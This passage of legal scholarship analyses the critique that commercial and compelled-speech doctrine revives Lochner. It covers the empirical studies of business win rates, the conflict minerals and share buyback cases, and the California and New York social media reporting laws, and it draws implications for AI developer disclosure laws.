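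Keith Whittington, in *The Troublesome Case of Lochner*, calls *Lochner* the "poster child" of substantive due process, the idea that the due process clause limits what a legislature may enact as well as how it proceeds. A few libertarian scholars defend the decision, but most lawyers treat it as an example of bad judging. Calling a ruling Lochnerian means accusing the judges of overriding an elected legislature because they preferred a different economic policy.

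### The comparison from Jackson to Kagan

Kessler (2016) points out in *The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* that complaints that free speech could become a new liberty of contract are older than any right to advertise. In the 1940s, liberal justices struck down local taxes on peddling because Jehovah's Witnesses sold religious literature door to door as part of their faith. Justice Jackson, who wrote *Barnette*, warned in dissent that they were repeating the errors of the *Lochner* era.

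In *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), a dispute over handbills for a submarine exhibition, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not limit government regulation of purely commercial advertising. It reversed itself in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a case in which consumers challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices.

Justice Rehnquist, a conservative who usually sided with business, was the only dissenter. He wrote that nothing in the Constitution required Virginia's legislature "to hew to the teachings of Adam Smith". Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted corporate spending on referendums. Rehnquist argued that corporations are created by state law and have no natural right to political speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980),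 he named *Lochner* and accused the majority of returning to a "bygone era" in which judges replaced a state's policies with their own.

Justice Breyer quoted that passage in *Sorrell*, the case about Vermont's prescription records. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion adapted Holmes in reply, saying that the Constitution does not enact Spencer's book but "[i]t does enact the First Amendment". This is a real difference, since the constitutional text mentions speech but not a general right to make contracts free of regulation, though it does not settle whether selling prescription records is speech.

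In *NIFLA*, Breyer argued that the majority had gone further than the *Lochner*-era Court, which had deferred to the states on medical regulation. Justice Kagan made the broadest version of the complaint in her dissent in *Janus*, the union fees case. She wrote that almost all economic policy touches speech because speech is part of every human activity, and she foresaw "black-robed rulers overriding citizens' choices" at every turn.

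### The scholars' argument

According to the law professor Genevieve Lakier, critics who make the comparison to *Lochner* usually mean that courts have extended constitutional protection to advertising, corporate speech and other expression made for profit, or have protected it too much. After *Janus*, Black (2022) welcomed readers to a "Second Lochner Era". *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023), an article in the Washington University Law Review, extends the criticism to claims that the Constitution protects automated output, such as robocalls and the posts of social media bots.

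*The New Lochner* (Shanor, 2016) develops the argument at length, partly by tracing a change in how governments regulate. Since at least the Reagan administration, agencies have moved from banning conduct toward giving people information and letting them choose. Executive orders under Presidents Clinton and Obama told agencies to consider such alternatives, and business groups encouraged the change. For decades the tobacco industry and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce fought direct regulation of cigarettes while accepting occasional compromises on warning labels, and tobacco companies later attacked warnings on First Amendment grounds. Warnings are milder than bans but easier to challenge, because a duty to print a warning looks like a rule about speech rather than conduct. The frontier AI laws fit this pattern, since they largely leave developers free to build what they like but require them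 to publish information about it.

Shanor also describes an organized campaign. In August 1971 Lewis Powell, then a lawyer in private practice, sent the Chamber a memorandum urging business to use the courts, which he thought might be the most important instrument of social and political change. Within months he joined the Supreme Court, where he later wrote *Central Hudson* and the lead opinion in *Pacific Gas and Electric*. The Chamber distributed the memorandum widely, doubled its membership between 1974 and 1980, and set up a litigation center that has argued for commercial speech rights. Shanor admits that it is hard to establish causes from a history like this. The campaign explains why so many cases reached the courts, but it does not show that the courts decided them wrongly.

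Shanor's central claim is that nearly everything people do involves communication. A car buyer talks to the dealer and signs a contract, and a bank robber demands the money. If all communication counted as speech, the scope of the First Amendment would determine how much government could regulate. She reads *Sorrell* literally, to mean that a law burdening speech because of its content faces heightened scrutiny. Every disclosure mandate prescribes content, so warning labels, securities filings and tax returns would all be suspect. So would fraud law, which depends on what the speaker said. She concludes that such an unlimited liberty would make self-government impossible, so courts must reject it.

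She distinguishes the old doctrine from the new. She argues that judges of the *Lochner* era took the common law's distribution of property and contract rights as natural, whereas judges now take it as obvious what speech is. The newer doctrine can reach more laws. It also draws support from people who admire the First Amendment's record on political dissent, and it lets judges keep condemning *Lochner* while reaching similar results.

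The argument depends on reading *Sorrell* literally, which courts have declined to do. Fifteen years after that decision, the government can still require companies to file tax returns. The Court has narrowed *Reed*'s rule about content, and its opinion in *Chiles* treated lighter review of factual commercial disclosures as a long tradition. Shanor's point that the doctrine lacks a stated limit is more persuasive than her forecast, because the justices have protected most regulation without saying exactly why. She discloses in a footnote that she was involved in litigation over Berkeley's cell phone notice, which gave her a stake in the dispute.

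Post and Shanor's *Adam Smith's First Amendment* (2015) makes the narrower point that a company escapes lenient rational basis review when it recasts its objection to an economic regulation as a speech claim. Leslie Kendrick's *First Amendment Expansionism* (2015) also addresses this pressure to bring new activities within First Amendment coverage. Frederick Schauer, whom Shanor cites, calls it opportunism, because litigants often turn to free speech when no other legal argument is available.

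Alan Chen is a more reluctant critic. In *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State* (2022), he says he has hesitated to join the outcry about Lochnerism, partly because some of the rulings that critics dislike could also protect speech in more traditional settings. The compelled-speech cases trouble him much more. He thinks *NIFLA* turned a phrase from a lawyer advertising case into a test that could undo ordinary regulation, since people now dispute even well-established facts about climate change, masks and elections. If a dispute is enough to make a fact controversial, a company can defeat a disclosure rule by pointing to people who deny the fact.

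Chen proposes that a mandate should normally survive if the required facts are true, the demand is reasonable and publication serves a legitimate state interest. He would make exceptions, including for some words that characterize facts instead of stating them. His position suits disclosure law better than the general charge of Lochnerism does, because it explains why a factual report and an official opinion deserve different treatment.

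### Two counts of Supreme Court cases

Coates (2015), in *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, tried to measure what he called the corporate takeover of the First Amendment. He took 423 Supreme Court decisions on speech, press and assembly from a database that covered 1946 to December 2014 when he downloaded it. He recorded whether each case involved a business, an individual or some other party, and who won. He counted companies, trade associations, banks and broadcasters as businesses, but counted bookstores, cinemas and publishers only if the case name showed that they were incorporated.

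Businesses were involved in 26 percent of the 176 cases before *Virginia Pharmacy* and 34 percent of the 246 cases after it. Their win rate rose from 20 to 55 percent, and individuals' win rate rose from 41 to 55 percent. Coates also found that every business that persuaded the Court to strike down a law on First Amendment grounds before 1976 was in the business of expression, such as a newspaper or a film company. Later winners included drug companies that wanted to advertise.

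Adam Liptak reported the study in the New York Times in *Corporations Take First Amendment and Apply It Liberally* (2015). He thought Coates an unlikely source because Coates taught business law at Harvard and had been a partner in a prominent corporate firm. Coates was less neutral than that background suggests, since Free Speech For People's *New York Times Article Shines Light On New Scholarship* (2015) identifies him as a longtime member of its legal advisory committee, and the group campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations. His coding rules are public, though, so other scholars could check his figures.

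Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2018), in *6+ Decades of Freedom of Expression in the U.S. Supreme Court*, used the same database and got a different result. They took the 338 orally argued cases from the 1953 to 2017 terms, added cases on association and petitioning, and asked only whether the party claiming a violation was a business. Businesses brought 32.7 percent of the claims before *Virginia Pharmacy* and 30.2 percent after. They won 54.1 percent of their cases before and 56.9 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

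The two studies nearly agree about the years after 1976 but differ on the earlier ones. For those years, their percentages imply that Coates counted about nine business wins in some 46 cases, while Epstein and colleagues counted twenty in 37. Coates included cases in which a business defended a law against a union, but he says that excluding them lowers the early win rate further, so they cannot explain the gap. The classification of bookstores and publishers may explain part of it. Given this disagreement, the jump from 20 to 55 percent is too uncertain to support much of the argument. The change in the kind of business that wins is more reliable, although it follows partly from the law, since advertisers could hardly win while *Chrestensen* stood.

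Epstein and colleagues found that the Roberts Court had heard only five business claims in 40 expression cases up to 2018. Business won four of the five, or 80 percent, and losing one of those four would have cut the figure to 60 percent. The researchers called their findings on business "inconclusive at best".

The pattern was clearer when cases were sorted by whether the disputed expression tended to promote liberal or conservative causes. In the Roberts Court, 26 of the 40 cases involved conservative expression, compared with five of 60 under Chief Justice Earl Warren. Conservative speakers won 69 percent of their Roberts Court cases (roughly 18 of 26), and liberal speakers won 21 percent (roughly three of 14). Republican appointees supported conservative speech in 68 percent of their votes and liberal speech in 24 percent. Democratic appointees supported conservative speech in 42 percent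 and liberal speech in 47 percent. An ideological preference fits the cases about pregnancy centers, unions and charity donors better than a simple preference for business does. This pattern gives little guidance on AI reporting laws, because a developer's objection to publishing safety information is not clearly liberal or conservative.

Both studies end before most of the later decisions described above, and those decisions do not fit a pattern of steady business victories. Among business speakers, 303 Creative won, while a billboard company in *City of Austin*, TikTok, and the pornography trade association in *Free Speech Coalition* lost. *Moody* ended without a final winner. These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, and the tally depends on whether Lorie Smith, who owned 303 Creative, counts as a company or an artist.

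### How the choice of cases changes a win rate

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases, so Coates also looked at the federal appeals courts, which must hear most appeals. He found 414 appeals decisions that cited *Central Hudson* through 2014, and the five-year count rose from 50 in 1980–84 to 79 in 2010–14. Citations of two other landmark decisions, on illegally obtained evidence and on abortion, declined over time. The *Central Hudson* citations show that lawyers were using the test, but not that it helped them win.

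For 2014, Coates reported that business won five of ten cases. His table lists 14 decisions, so business won 36 percent of the total. One of the ten was a suit by the basketball player Michael Jordan against a supermarket chain, which had raised commercial speech as a defense. Excluding that suit, business won five of the nine cases it brought against government, or 56 percent. Coates describes two of the nine as attempts to avoid disclosure requirements, and the companies won one of them. All of these figures are correct, but they cover different sets of cases.

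Case selection also distorts win rates, though less visibly. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties usually settle when both sides can predict the result, so the disputes that reach judgment are the close ones and win rates tend toward 50 percent. Coates acknowledges this problem and notes that his figures after 1976 are consistent with it.

Suppose a state has 100 disclosure rules, and under a lenient test only ten are open to serious doubt. Companies challenge those ten and win five cases. If the courts then adopt a stricter test that puts thirty rules in doubt, companies challenge all thirty and win fifteen. Another ten rules are now so hard to defend that the state withdraws them as soon as a company threatens to sue. Business has won half its cases under both tests, so a researcher who looked only at the win rate in decided cases would report no change, even though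 the state lost five rules under the lenient test and 25 under the stricter one.

Win rates can also exaggerate the effect on regulation. Under the lenient test in this example, 95 of the 100 rules survived, even though it sounds alarming that business wins half its speech cases. Showing that the First Amendment is undoing regulation requires knowing how many rules exist and how many companies comply without suing, and neither study counted that.

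### What no count of wins can measure

A legislature that expects to lose in court may never pass a law, or may replace an exact figure with a range or a published report with a confidential filing. Agencies may settle for a weaker rule to avoid years of litigation. Some companies never sue over rules they might defeat, because compliance is cheap or a lawsuit would look bad. A database of decisions records none of these choices, so nobody can tell from win rates whether the caution of legislatures and agencies has a larger effect on regulation than companies' decisions not to sue.

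Counting wins by type of party also gives every case equal weight and misses who else benefits. *NIFLA* counts as one victory for pregnancy centers, but it changed how lower courts read *Zauderer* and so affected companies that had nothing to do with the case. *Citizens United* was a nonprofit corporation, and its victory freed for-profit companies to spend money on elections.

A count of wins also cannot show whether a court was right to strike down a law. Coates objects to a 2015 appeals ruling on the juice maker POM Wonderful. The Federal Trade Commission wanted at least two randomized trials to support certain health claims, and the judges thought one might be enough. Coates argues that *Central Hudson*'s requirement of a close fit let the judges substitute their own view of the science, as critics of *Lochner* say Peckham did with the health of bakers. A defender of the ruling would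 answer that a sound trial is useful to shoppers even if nobody has repeated it. Counting the case as a business win does not help resolve this disagreement about evidence and deference.

### Replies on behalf of speakers and listeners

Not every scholar accepts the charge of Lochnerism, and Chen cites Enrique Armijo's *Faint-Hearted First Amendment Lochnerism* (2020) for a different view. One reply is that commercial speech rights serve audiences as well as sellers. The Virginia plaintiffs in 1976 were consumers who wanted to compare drug prices, and the Court thought their interest in that information might be stronger than their interest in urgent political debate. A study that counts a successful advertising challenge as a win for business leaves those consumers out.

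The same reply answers part of Coates's objection to corporate speakers. He points out that IMS Health, the lead company in *Sorrell*, had more than 7,000 employees and thousands of shareholders, almost none of whom had any say in the decision to sue. If the right exists for the audience, the speaker's internal affairs matter less. But the drug price advertising in the Virginia case gave consumers information they wanted, whereas Vermont doctors were asked to accept sales pitches based on their own records, and the law let any doctor consent. The listeners' interests therefore less clearly favored protecting the speech in *Sorrell*.

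Small speakers have also gained from commercial speech protection. Coates notes that individuals who bring commercial speech cases are often professionals such as lawyers, accountants and optometrists, who work under advertising rules that protect established competitors as well as the public. Shanor's list of cases includes suits by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, for tour guides who objected to licensing. The guides won in Washington, D.C., and lost in New Orleans. A rule that a large company can easily follow may stop a self-employed person from working, so cutting back commercial speech protection would affect small speakers as well as corporations.

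These replies are strongest where the government has silenced someone and weaker against a disclosure mandate, which normally gives the audience more information, as Justice White reasoned in *Zauderer*. A business that defends its advertising by citing the listener's interest in information has trouble explaining why that interest should defeat a requirement to state a relevant fact, unless the required statement is misleading or so long that it drowns out the rest of the ad.

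In *Compelled Commercial Speech and the Consumer "Right to Know"* (2016), Jonathan Adler argues that consumers' desire for information does not by itself justify forcing a company to provide it. People may be curious about almost anything, including how a product was made and what its maker believes, so a right to know would have no natural limit. Shanor makes a similar objection to the right not to speak, which she says has no stopping point. Adler's objection applies less to a rule aimed at a specific harm, such as a duty to report a serious safety incident, than to one based only on the public's interest in how companies train their models.

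## Why routine reporting long escaped review, and the conflict minerals case

For decades, almost nobody challenged the routine reporting that American companies do, even though most of it would be open to challenge if the right not to speak covered every fact a company would rather not state. Judges and scholars have offered several explanations, some of which would protect an AI reporting law much better than others.

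### What companies already report

Publicly traded companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online. Companies file tax returns with the Internal Revenue Service, which keeps them confidential. Since the late 1980s, factories that use listed toxic chemicals have had to report how much they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Drug makers print a medicine's generic name, uses and hazards on the packaging or on a leaflet inside. Most employers with more than ten workers keep a log of serious injuries and post a yearly summary in the workplace.

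Chen adds many more examples, from professional licenses on office walls to calorie counts on food and hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Some of this reporting requires judgment as well as fact. Public companies have to describe the main risks to their business, and their managers have to discuss trends they expect to affect results. Companies therefore had to put judgments about risk into words before any AI law existed, although these judgments go to investors deciding whether to buy a share.

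### Speech outside First Amendment coverage

The best-known explanation comes from the law professor Frederick Schauer, who argued in a 2004 Harvard Law Review article that most securities regulation falls outside First Amendment coverage, so courts can uphold it without applying even a lenient test. Federal law limits what a company may say to investors before it sells them new shares, and the SEC reviews the sales document in advance. Courts would call the same treatment of a newspaper censorship. Schauer found that free speech arguments are also absent from the law of contracts, price-fixing agreements and much of the law of evidence. He doubted that any single theory of free speech explains where coverage stops, and he attributed much of the boundary to history, politics and culture.

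Habit accurately explains why courts left routine reporting outside First Amendment review, but it is weaker as a justification. The exemption lasts only as long as lawyers accept it, and a lawyer whose client dislikes a new reporting duty has good reason to challenge that duty in court.

The Supreme Court came closest to endorsing the boundary in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978). Albert Ohralik, a lawyer, had pressed two eighteen-year-olds injured in a car accident to hire him, visiting one in her hospital room. The Court upheld his punishment. Justice Powell wrote that a state keeps its power to regulate harmful commercial activity even when speech is part of it. He listed several kinds of communication that governments regulate "without offending the First Amendment", including corporate proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, and the exchange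 of information about securities.

Government lawyers often quote that list, but it is a side remark in *Ohralik*, a case about a lawyer's visits to solicit clients. Nobody in the case had challenged securities law, and Powell did not explain why it raised no First Amendment problem or say whether a legislature could add to the list. AI developers' safety reports have no comparable history, and *Chiles* makes it hard for a state to defend requiring them by pointing to the history of securities filings.

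### Reports that only an agency reads

Some judges have considered who receives the information rather than what it is about. Federal law requires businesses that receive more than $10,000 in cash to tell the Internal Revenue Service who paid. Richard Sindel, a criminal defense lawyer, left his clients' names off the form and argued that the government could not compel him to supply them. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected his First Amendment claim. The court relied on Justice Murphy's point in *Barnette* about compelled testimony, and added that Sindel only had to give information to the government, not spread a message he disagreed with.

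The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned similarly in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). Large investment managers must report their shareholdings to the SEC every quarter. Full Value regarded its holdings as trade secrets and did not want to file. The court held that Full Value had no First Amendment right to keep the information from the SEC, the only audience at that stage. It declined to rule on whether the SEC could publish the holdings because the SEC had not yet done so.

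Chen's account of the harms of compelled speech helps explain these rulings. One such harm is misattribution, in which listeners credit a speaker with the government's ideas. A tax official reading a form is unlikely to make that mistake.

But this explanation covers only some routine reporting, such as tax returns. Securities filings and toxic-release reports go to an agency that then publishes them, and drug labels go straight to the public. Courts can also strike down a law that requires only private reporting to the government, as *Bonta* showed for charity donor lists.

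### Few lawsuits and a lenient test

Some parties did sue. Besides Sindel and Full Value, Chen cites a failed 1975 challenge to the rule that employers must post a federal notice about workplace safety. Still, most companies had little reason to go to court. Routine reports cost little compared with litigation, competitors have to file them too, and investors would distrust a company that fought to withhold its accounts.

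Lawyers also expected challenges to reporting rules to fail. Until 1976 the Constitution did not protect purely commercial speech, and from 1985 *Zauderer* gave governments a test that was easy to pass. *Zauderer* does not explain why challenges were rare in earlier decades, and it has little to do with tax returns, which are not commercial speech in any ordinary sense. Its influence is easier to see in what happened when the D.C. Circuit narrowed it. In August 2012 the court confined *Zauderer* to preventing deception and struck down graphic warnings for cigarette packets. In 2013 it struck down a rule that made employers post a notice about workers' right to unionize. It based that decision on a labor statute but drew on compelled-speech cases to interpret the statute.

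The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, brought the 2013 case. By then it had also sued the SEC over conflict minerals.

### What Congress and the SEC required on conflict minerals

That lawsuit ended with the D.C. Circuit's decision in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). The case is the best test of how far a challenge to an official report can reach, because the challengers attacked a few words in a very large reporting scheme.

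Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo financed a long war partly by extorting money from mines that produce gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. Manufacturers use these metals in phones, computers, lighting and car parts. Congress responded in 2010 with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation. The section ordered the SEC to make companies disclose each year whether any of these minerals needed for their products came from Congo or an adjoining country. If any did, the company had to report how it had traced them, obtain a private audit of the report, and list any products that were not "DRC conflict free". Congress defined a product as "DRC conflict free" if its minerals did not directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups in the region.

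The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012 by a vote of three to two. The rule covers companies that file reports with the SEC and need any amount of the four minerals. A covered company must make a reasonable inquiry into where the minerals came from. If it has reason to believe that they may have come from the region, it must investigate its supply chain. Unless the investigation removes that suspicion, the company must file a conflict minerals report and post it on its website. As adopted, the rule required the report to identify products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

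The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first and between $207 million and $609 million a year afterwards. It could not put a figure on the benefits because it had no data on how much disclosure would reduce violence in Congo.

### The 2014 ruling on the label

The Association challenged much of the rule on administrative law grounds and lost every one of those arguments. Its First Amendment claim was far narrower, and its lawyer confirmed at oral argument that the label was the only part of the report the group objected to on free speech grounds.

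In April 2014 Judge Raymond Randolph, writing for two of the three judges, held that the SEC could not make companies use the label. The government had not claimed to be preventing deception, so under the court's own precedents *Zauderer* did not apply. Randolph also doubted that the label was factual. He called it a metaphor that conveyed moral responsibility for the war, and wrote that the law compelled a company "to confess blood on its hands".

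Randolph then found that the label failed *Central Hudson*. Companies could have described their products in their own words, or the SEC could have used their reports to compile its own list of products linked to the war. The SEC had offered no evidence that either method would work less well. The agency pointed out that companies were free to explain the label, but Randolph answered that nearly everyone the government compels to speak can add an explanation.

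Amnesty International, which had joined the case on the SEC's side, argued that the government's broad power over securities called for relaxed review, a position close to Schauer's boundary. Randolph refused because, on that view, Congress could use annual reports to make companies disclose almost anything, including their directors' political ideologies. He did not say that ordinary financial reporting was in danger, but his answer means that Congress cannot secure relaxed review for a new disclosure duty just by placing it in a securities statute.

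### Meat labels and the full court

Judge Sri Srinivasan had wanted to postpone the free speech question because the full D.C. Circuit was about to hear a case on whether *Zauderer* applied only to disclosures meant to prevent deception. That case concerned a rule requiring labels on cuts of meat to show where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. In July 2014, nine of the eleven judges upheld the rule in *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture*. Judge Stephen Williams's majority opinion extended *Zauderer* to other government interests and overruled the part of Randolph's April opinion that had said otherwise.

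The meat companies claimed that the labels served only idle curiosity. Williams disagreed, partly because Congress had required origin labels on various goods since 1890. He also cited the danger of food-borne disease and surveys in which 71 to 73 percent of consumers said they would pay for the information, although he accepted that people overstate this when they don't actually have to pay. Together, these made the government's interest substantial, so the court did not decide whether a lesser interest would be enough. An AI law would not have 125 years of similar labels to support it, but preventing a disaster is a weightier purpose than helping shoppers choose American beef.

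### The 2015 ruling and what it left standing

The SEC and Amnesty asked Randolph's panel to rehear the case. In August 2015 the panel reached the same result by a two-to-one vote, but for different reasons.

Randolph now held that *Zauderer* applies only to advertising and to product labels at the point of sale. He counted thirteen references to advertising in the four pages of the Supreme Court's discussion of compelled disclosure. Conflict minerals reports appear in SEC filings and on company websites, so they fell outside the test. Srinivasan, dissenting, said that no other court had drawn this line. He noted the odd result that a phrase on every package would get lenient review while the same phrase in one annual report would get a stricter test. He has the better argument, since a yearly report on a website burdens a company less than a label on every package. But the holding is precedent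 in the D.C. Circuit, where companies could challenge a federal AI disclosure rule, and most AI mandates require website reports.

The majority added that the rule would fail even if *Zauderer* could apply, because the government had not proved that disclosure would help Congo. Some evidence suggested that companies were avoiding the region and that miners who lost their work were joining armed groups. Srinivasan thought that judges should defer to Congress's prediction, and that a law should not become unconstitutional because of side effects that appear later. The majority's demand for proof may be the most dangerous part of the decision for AI legislation, because a state cannot easily prove that publishing safety frameworks prevents catastrophes that have never happened.

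Randolph also found the word "uncontroversial" hard to apply. He noted that in 1977 a court had upheld an order against egg producers who denied that eggs raise cholesterol, and that by 2015 a federal advisory committee saw no appreciable link between cholesterol in food and in the blood. Even the meat labels had led to an international trade dispute, which the United States lost. In his view, Congress's definition of "conflict free" did not make the phrase factual, because a legislature could define "fair trade" just as precisely and then make companies confess that their goods were not fair trade.

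The court struck down the statute and rule only "to the extent" that they required companies to use the label in SEC filings or on their websites. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment* reports that the rule's other requirements remained intact. Companies still had to trace their minerals and describe what they found, and another firm, Steptoe, did not expect their investigations or reports to change much. Srinivasan noted that some companies, including Canon, were already reporting in terms close to the statutory definition without using the label, apparently without objecting. He could not see why a shorthand for the definition should be unconstitutional if the definition itself was acceptable.

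The court did not decide whether the surviving duties satisfy the First Amendment, because the Association never challenged them on that ground. Still, it is telling that a well-funded opponent with sympathetic judges used the First Amendment only against the few words that assigned blame, and not against the costly reporting. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators writing AI laws to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

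### Reasons for share buybacks

Eight years later a different court upheld a duty that required more explanation than the minerals label did. In May 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to give their reasons for buying back their own shares and to file daily repurchase figures once a quarter. A company might, for example, think its shares are underpriced, which is good news for investors, or it might want to meet an accounting target or affect executives' pay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups argued that a company's reasons are opinions, and that buybacks are too controversial for *Zauderer*.

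In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected both arguments. Judge Jerry Smith relied on the court's earlier decision upholding Texas's rule that social media platforms must explain why they remove a post. If that explanation was factual and uncontroversial, he reasoned, so was an explanation of a share purchase. He read *NIFLA* as a decision about abortion, not about every disputed business topic. The rule also imposed little burden, because the explanation appeared only in SEC filings and companies wrote it themselves, whereas California had written the words in *NIFLA*.

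The two appeals courts seem to disagree about whether *Zauderer* covers reports filed with the SEC, but they did not quite address the same question. The parties in the Fifth Circuit accepted that the buyback rule concerned commercial speech, and Smith did not consider whether *Zauderer* is limited to advertisements and labels. The facts also differed, because the SEC prescribed a phrase about conflict minerals that implied guilt but let companies describe their buybacks in their own words, as Randolph had suggested in 2014. Most frontier AI laws resemble the buyback rule in this respect because developers write their own safety frameworks.

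The precedent is weaker than it looks. The Supreme Court vacated the Texas social media judgment in *Moody* the following year, although Justice Kagan also pointed the lower courts to *Zauderer* on the duty to explain. The buyback rule had other defects. Paul, Weiss' *Fifth Circuit Gives SEC 30 Days to Remedy Share Repurchase Rule* explains that the SEC had failed to answer the Chamber's comments or do a proper cost-benefit analysis. Debevoise (2023), another law firm, advised companies to keep preparing in case the SEC fixed the problems in time, but it did not, and the court vacated the rule in December. The ruling on those defects matters less to a state legislature, which does not have to do a federal cost-benefit analysis before it passes a law.

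### Confidential reports from AI developers

*Sindel* and *Full Value* give states a good argument that they can require AI developers to file confidential reports, such as the incident reports under California's SB 53. A developer that privately tells an official about a security breach does not carry a government message to the public. No customer will mistake the state's views for the company's, and the company can still say whatever it likes elsewhere. The state can also compare the duty to familiar ones, such as filing tax returns and answering a regulator's questions.

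Whether a reporting requirement escapes First Amendment review depends on who reads the report rather than where the company sends it. Companies filed conflict minerals reports with the SEC, but the SEC makes such filings public, and the court struck down the required label in those filings too. If a state collected AI reports in confidence and later published them in full, a developer could bring the claim that the judges postponed in *Full Value*. After *First Choice*, the developer might be able to sue without first handing over its records.

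Confidentiality also defeats much of the purpose of disclosure. The Toxics Release Inventory lets people who live near a factory compare it with others, and Congress wanted buyers and investors to avoid companies that financed the Congo war. Neither could happen if only officials saw the reports. If an AI incident report is confidential, a hospital that uses the same model gets no warning from it, outside researchers cannot use it to check the developer's account, and customers get no public promise to hold the company to. The report is useful only if the agency has people who understand it and are willing to act on it.

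A state could recover some of the benefit by publishing its own summary, much as Randolph suggested that the SEC compile its own list of products. Because the government would be speaking for itself, the developer would have a much weaker compelled-speech claim, though it could still object to the release of trade secrets. The state would have to be confident enough in its reading of the reports to publish the summary as its own.

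## Social media moderation reports in California and New York

California and New York have ordered large social media companies to tell the state attorney general how they moderate hate speech, disinformation and other disputed material. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, challenged both laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel blocked the parts of California's law that X had challenged. New York's law is nearly identical, but Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters that a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed X's case against it on August 26, 2026.

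### What the two laws require

California's AB 587, enacted in September 2022, requires social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service, including how users can flag a post and what the company may do about it. Twice a year, the companies must also send the attorney general a report containing their current terms, any changes and a description of how they moderate content, such as when automated systems pass a decision to a person. Because the attorney general publishes the reports, California could not defend them as filings that only officials read.

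X's appeal mainly concerned the parts of the report that name particular kinds of content. Under AB 587, a company must state whether its terms define hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and supply any definitions. California later added the distribution of controlled substances. The company must describe any policies meant to address these categories. It must also report how many posts it flagged in each category, how many it removed, how often users viewed them and how many appeals succeeded. The law does not require a company to define or remove anything. A company that omits or misstates required information faces a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

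New York's version, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, dates from December 2024 and is Article 42 of the state's General Business Law. It has the same revenue threshold and maximum penalty, but it gives companies 30 days to correct a violation. Its categories are the same as California's original five.

### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

X sued California in September 2023, and the trial judge, William Shubb, refused to block the law. He accepted that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no particular economic motive to write them, but he applied *Zauderer* because two appeals courts had done so for laws in Texas and Florida. He reasoned that the reports merely identified existing policies, and that a report is not controversial just because its subject is.

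The Ninth Circuit reversed. Judge Milan Smith first considered whether the category reports were commercial speech. They did not propose a sale, as California seemed to concede. The court had sometimes treated other statements as commercial, including contract negotiations and warnings on retail products, but Smith explained that those statements communicate the terms of an actual or possible transaction. In his view, a category report goes further because it reveals whether the company believes it should define and prohibit a given kind of speech.

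California argued that the law was only a transparency measure about a product. Smith accepted that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but he thought its opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, were not. Whether a company treats claims of election fraud as misinformation shows its position in a political argument, and he did not think that writing the position into a policy made it commercial. He also rejected the idea that the information was commercial because it might help people choose a platform. On that theory, he wrote, a state could require a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations and still get lenient review.

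Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California did not argue that the category reports could survive it. The judges found that the state was probably demanding more disclosure than it needed to inform users. The state might instead require a company to say whether it moderates a category without defining it, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. Smith wrote in a footnote that he was not approving either alternative, so a legislature that adopted one would still face legal risk.

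Sokhansanj and Arnold read the opinion as suggesting that a law could require companies to disclose existing moderation policies. That suggestion is narrow, because the court blocked the clause of AB 587 that asked for existing policies on the listed categories. California had argued that the law required only disclosure of existing policies, since a company with no policy on hate speech could say so, but Smith called this "immaterial or at least non-dispositive". He distinguished the Texas and Florida laws because they required platforms to describe their moderation without naming controversial subjects. A state in the Ninth Circuit is therefore safest asking for a company's policies in general, without picking the topics. Even that is uncertain, because the judges did not decide whether AB 587's more general reporting duties were constitutional.

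In early 2025 California conceded that the category provisions violate the First Amendment, agreed to pay X $345,576 for its legal costs, and kept the rest of the law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final judgment to March 2025. Companies must still post their terms, file them with the state and describe their moderation practices in general. The attorney general's office told Courthouse News that it would enforce these remaining requirements. Goldman, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, doubts that enforcement would achieve much, because he expects companies to respond with vague generalities. He also considers the duty to describe moderation practices unconstitutional, but X dropped its challenge as part of the settlement.

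### New York's hateful conduct law

New York's federal judges had considered a related law before they ruled on the Stop Hiding Hate Act. After a gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 and streamed the attack on Twitch, the legislature required social networks to let users report "hateful conduct" and to publish a policy on how they respond to those reports. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sued with the video site Rumble and its subsidiary Locals. The law took effect in December 2022, and a trial judge later blocked it.

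In *Volokh v. James* (2025), two of three Second Circuit judges concluded that the result depended on the statute's meaning. If it required networks to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct, which includes constitutionally protected speech, it would fail even intermediate scrutiny. If networks could comply by publishing their own policy without using the definition, *Zauderer* would apply and the law would survive. The court asked New York's highest court which reading was correct. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026), that court answered in June 2026 that companies do not have to adhere to the state's definition. The federal case then returned to the Second Circuit.

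### *X Corp. v. James*

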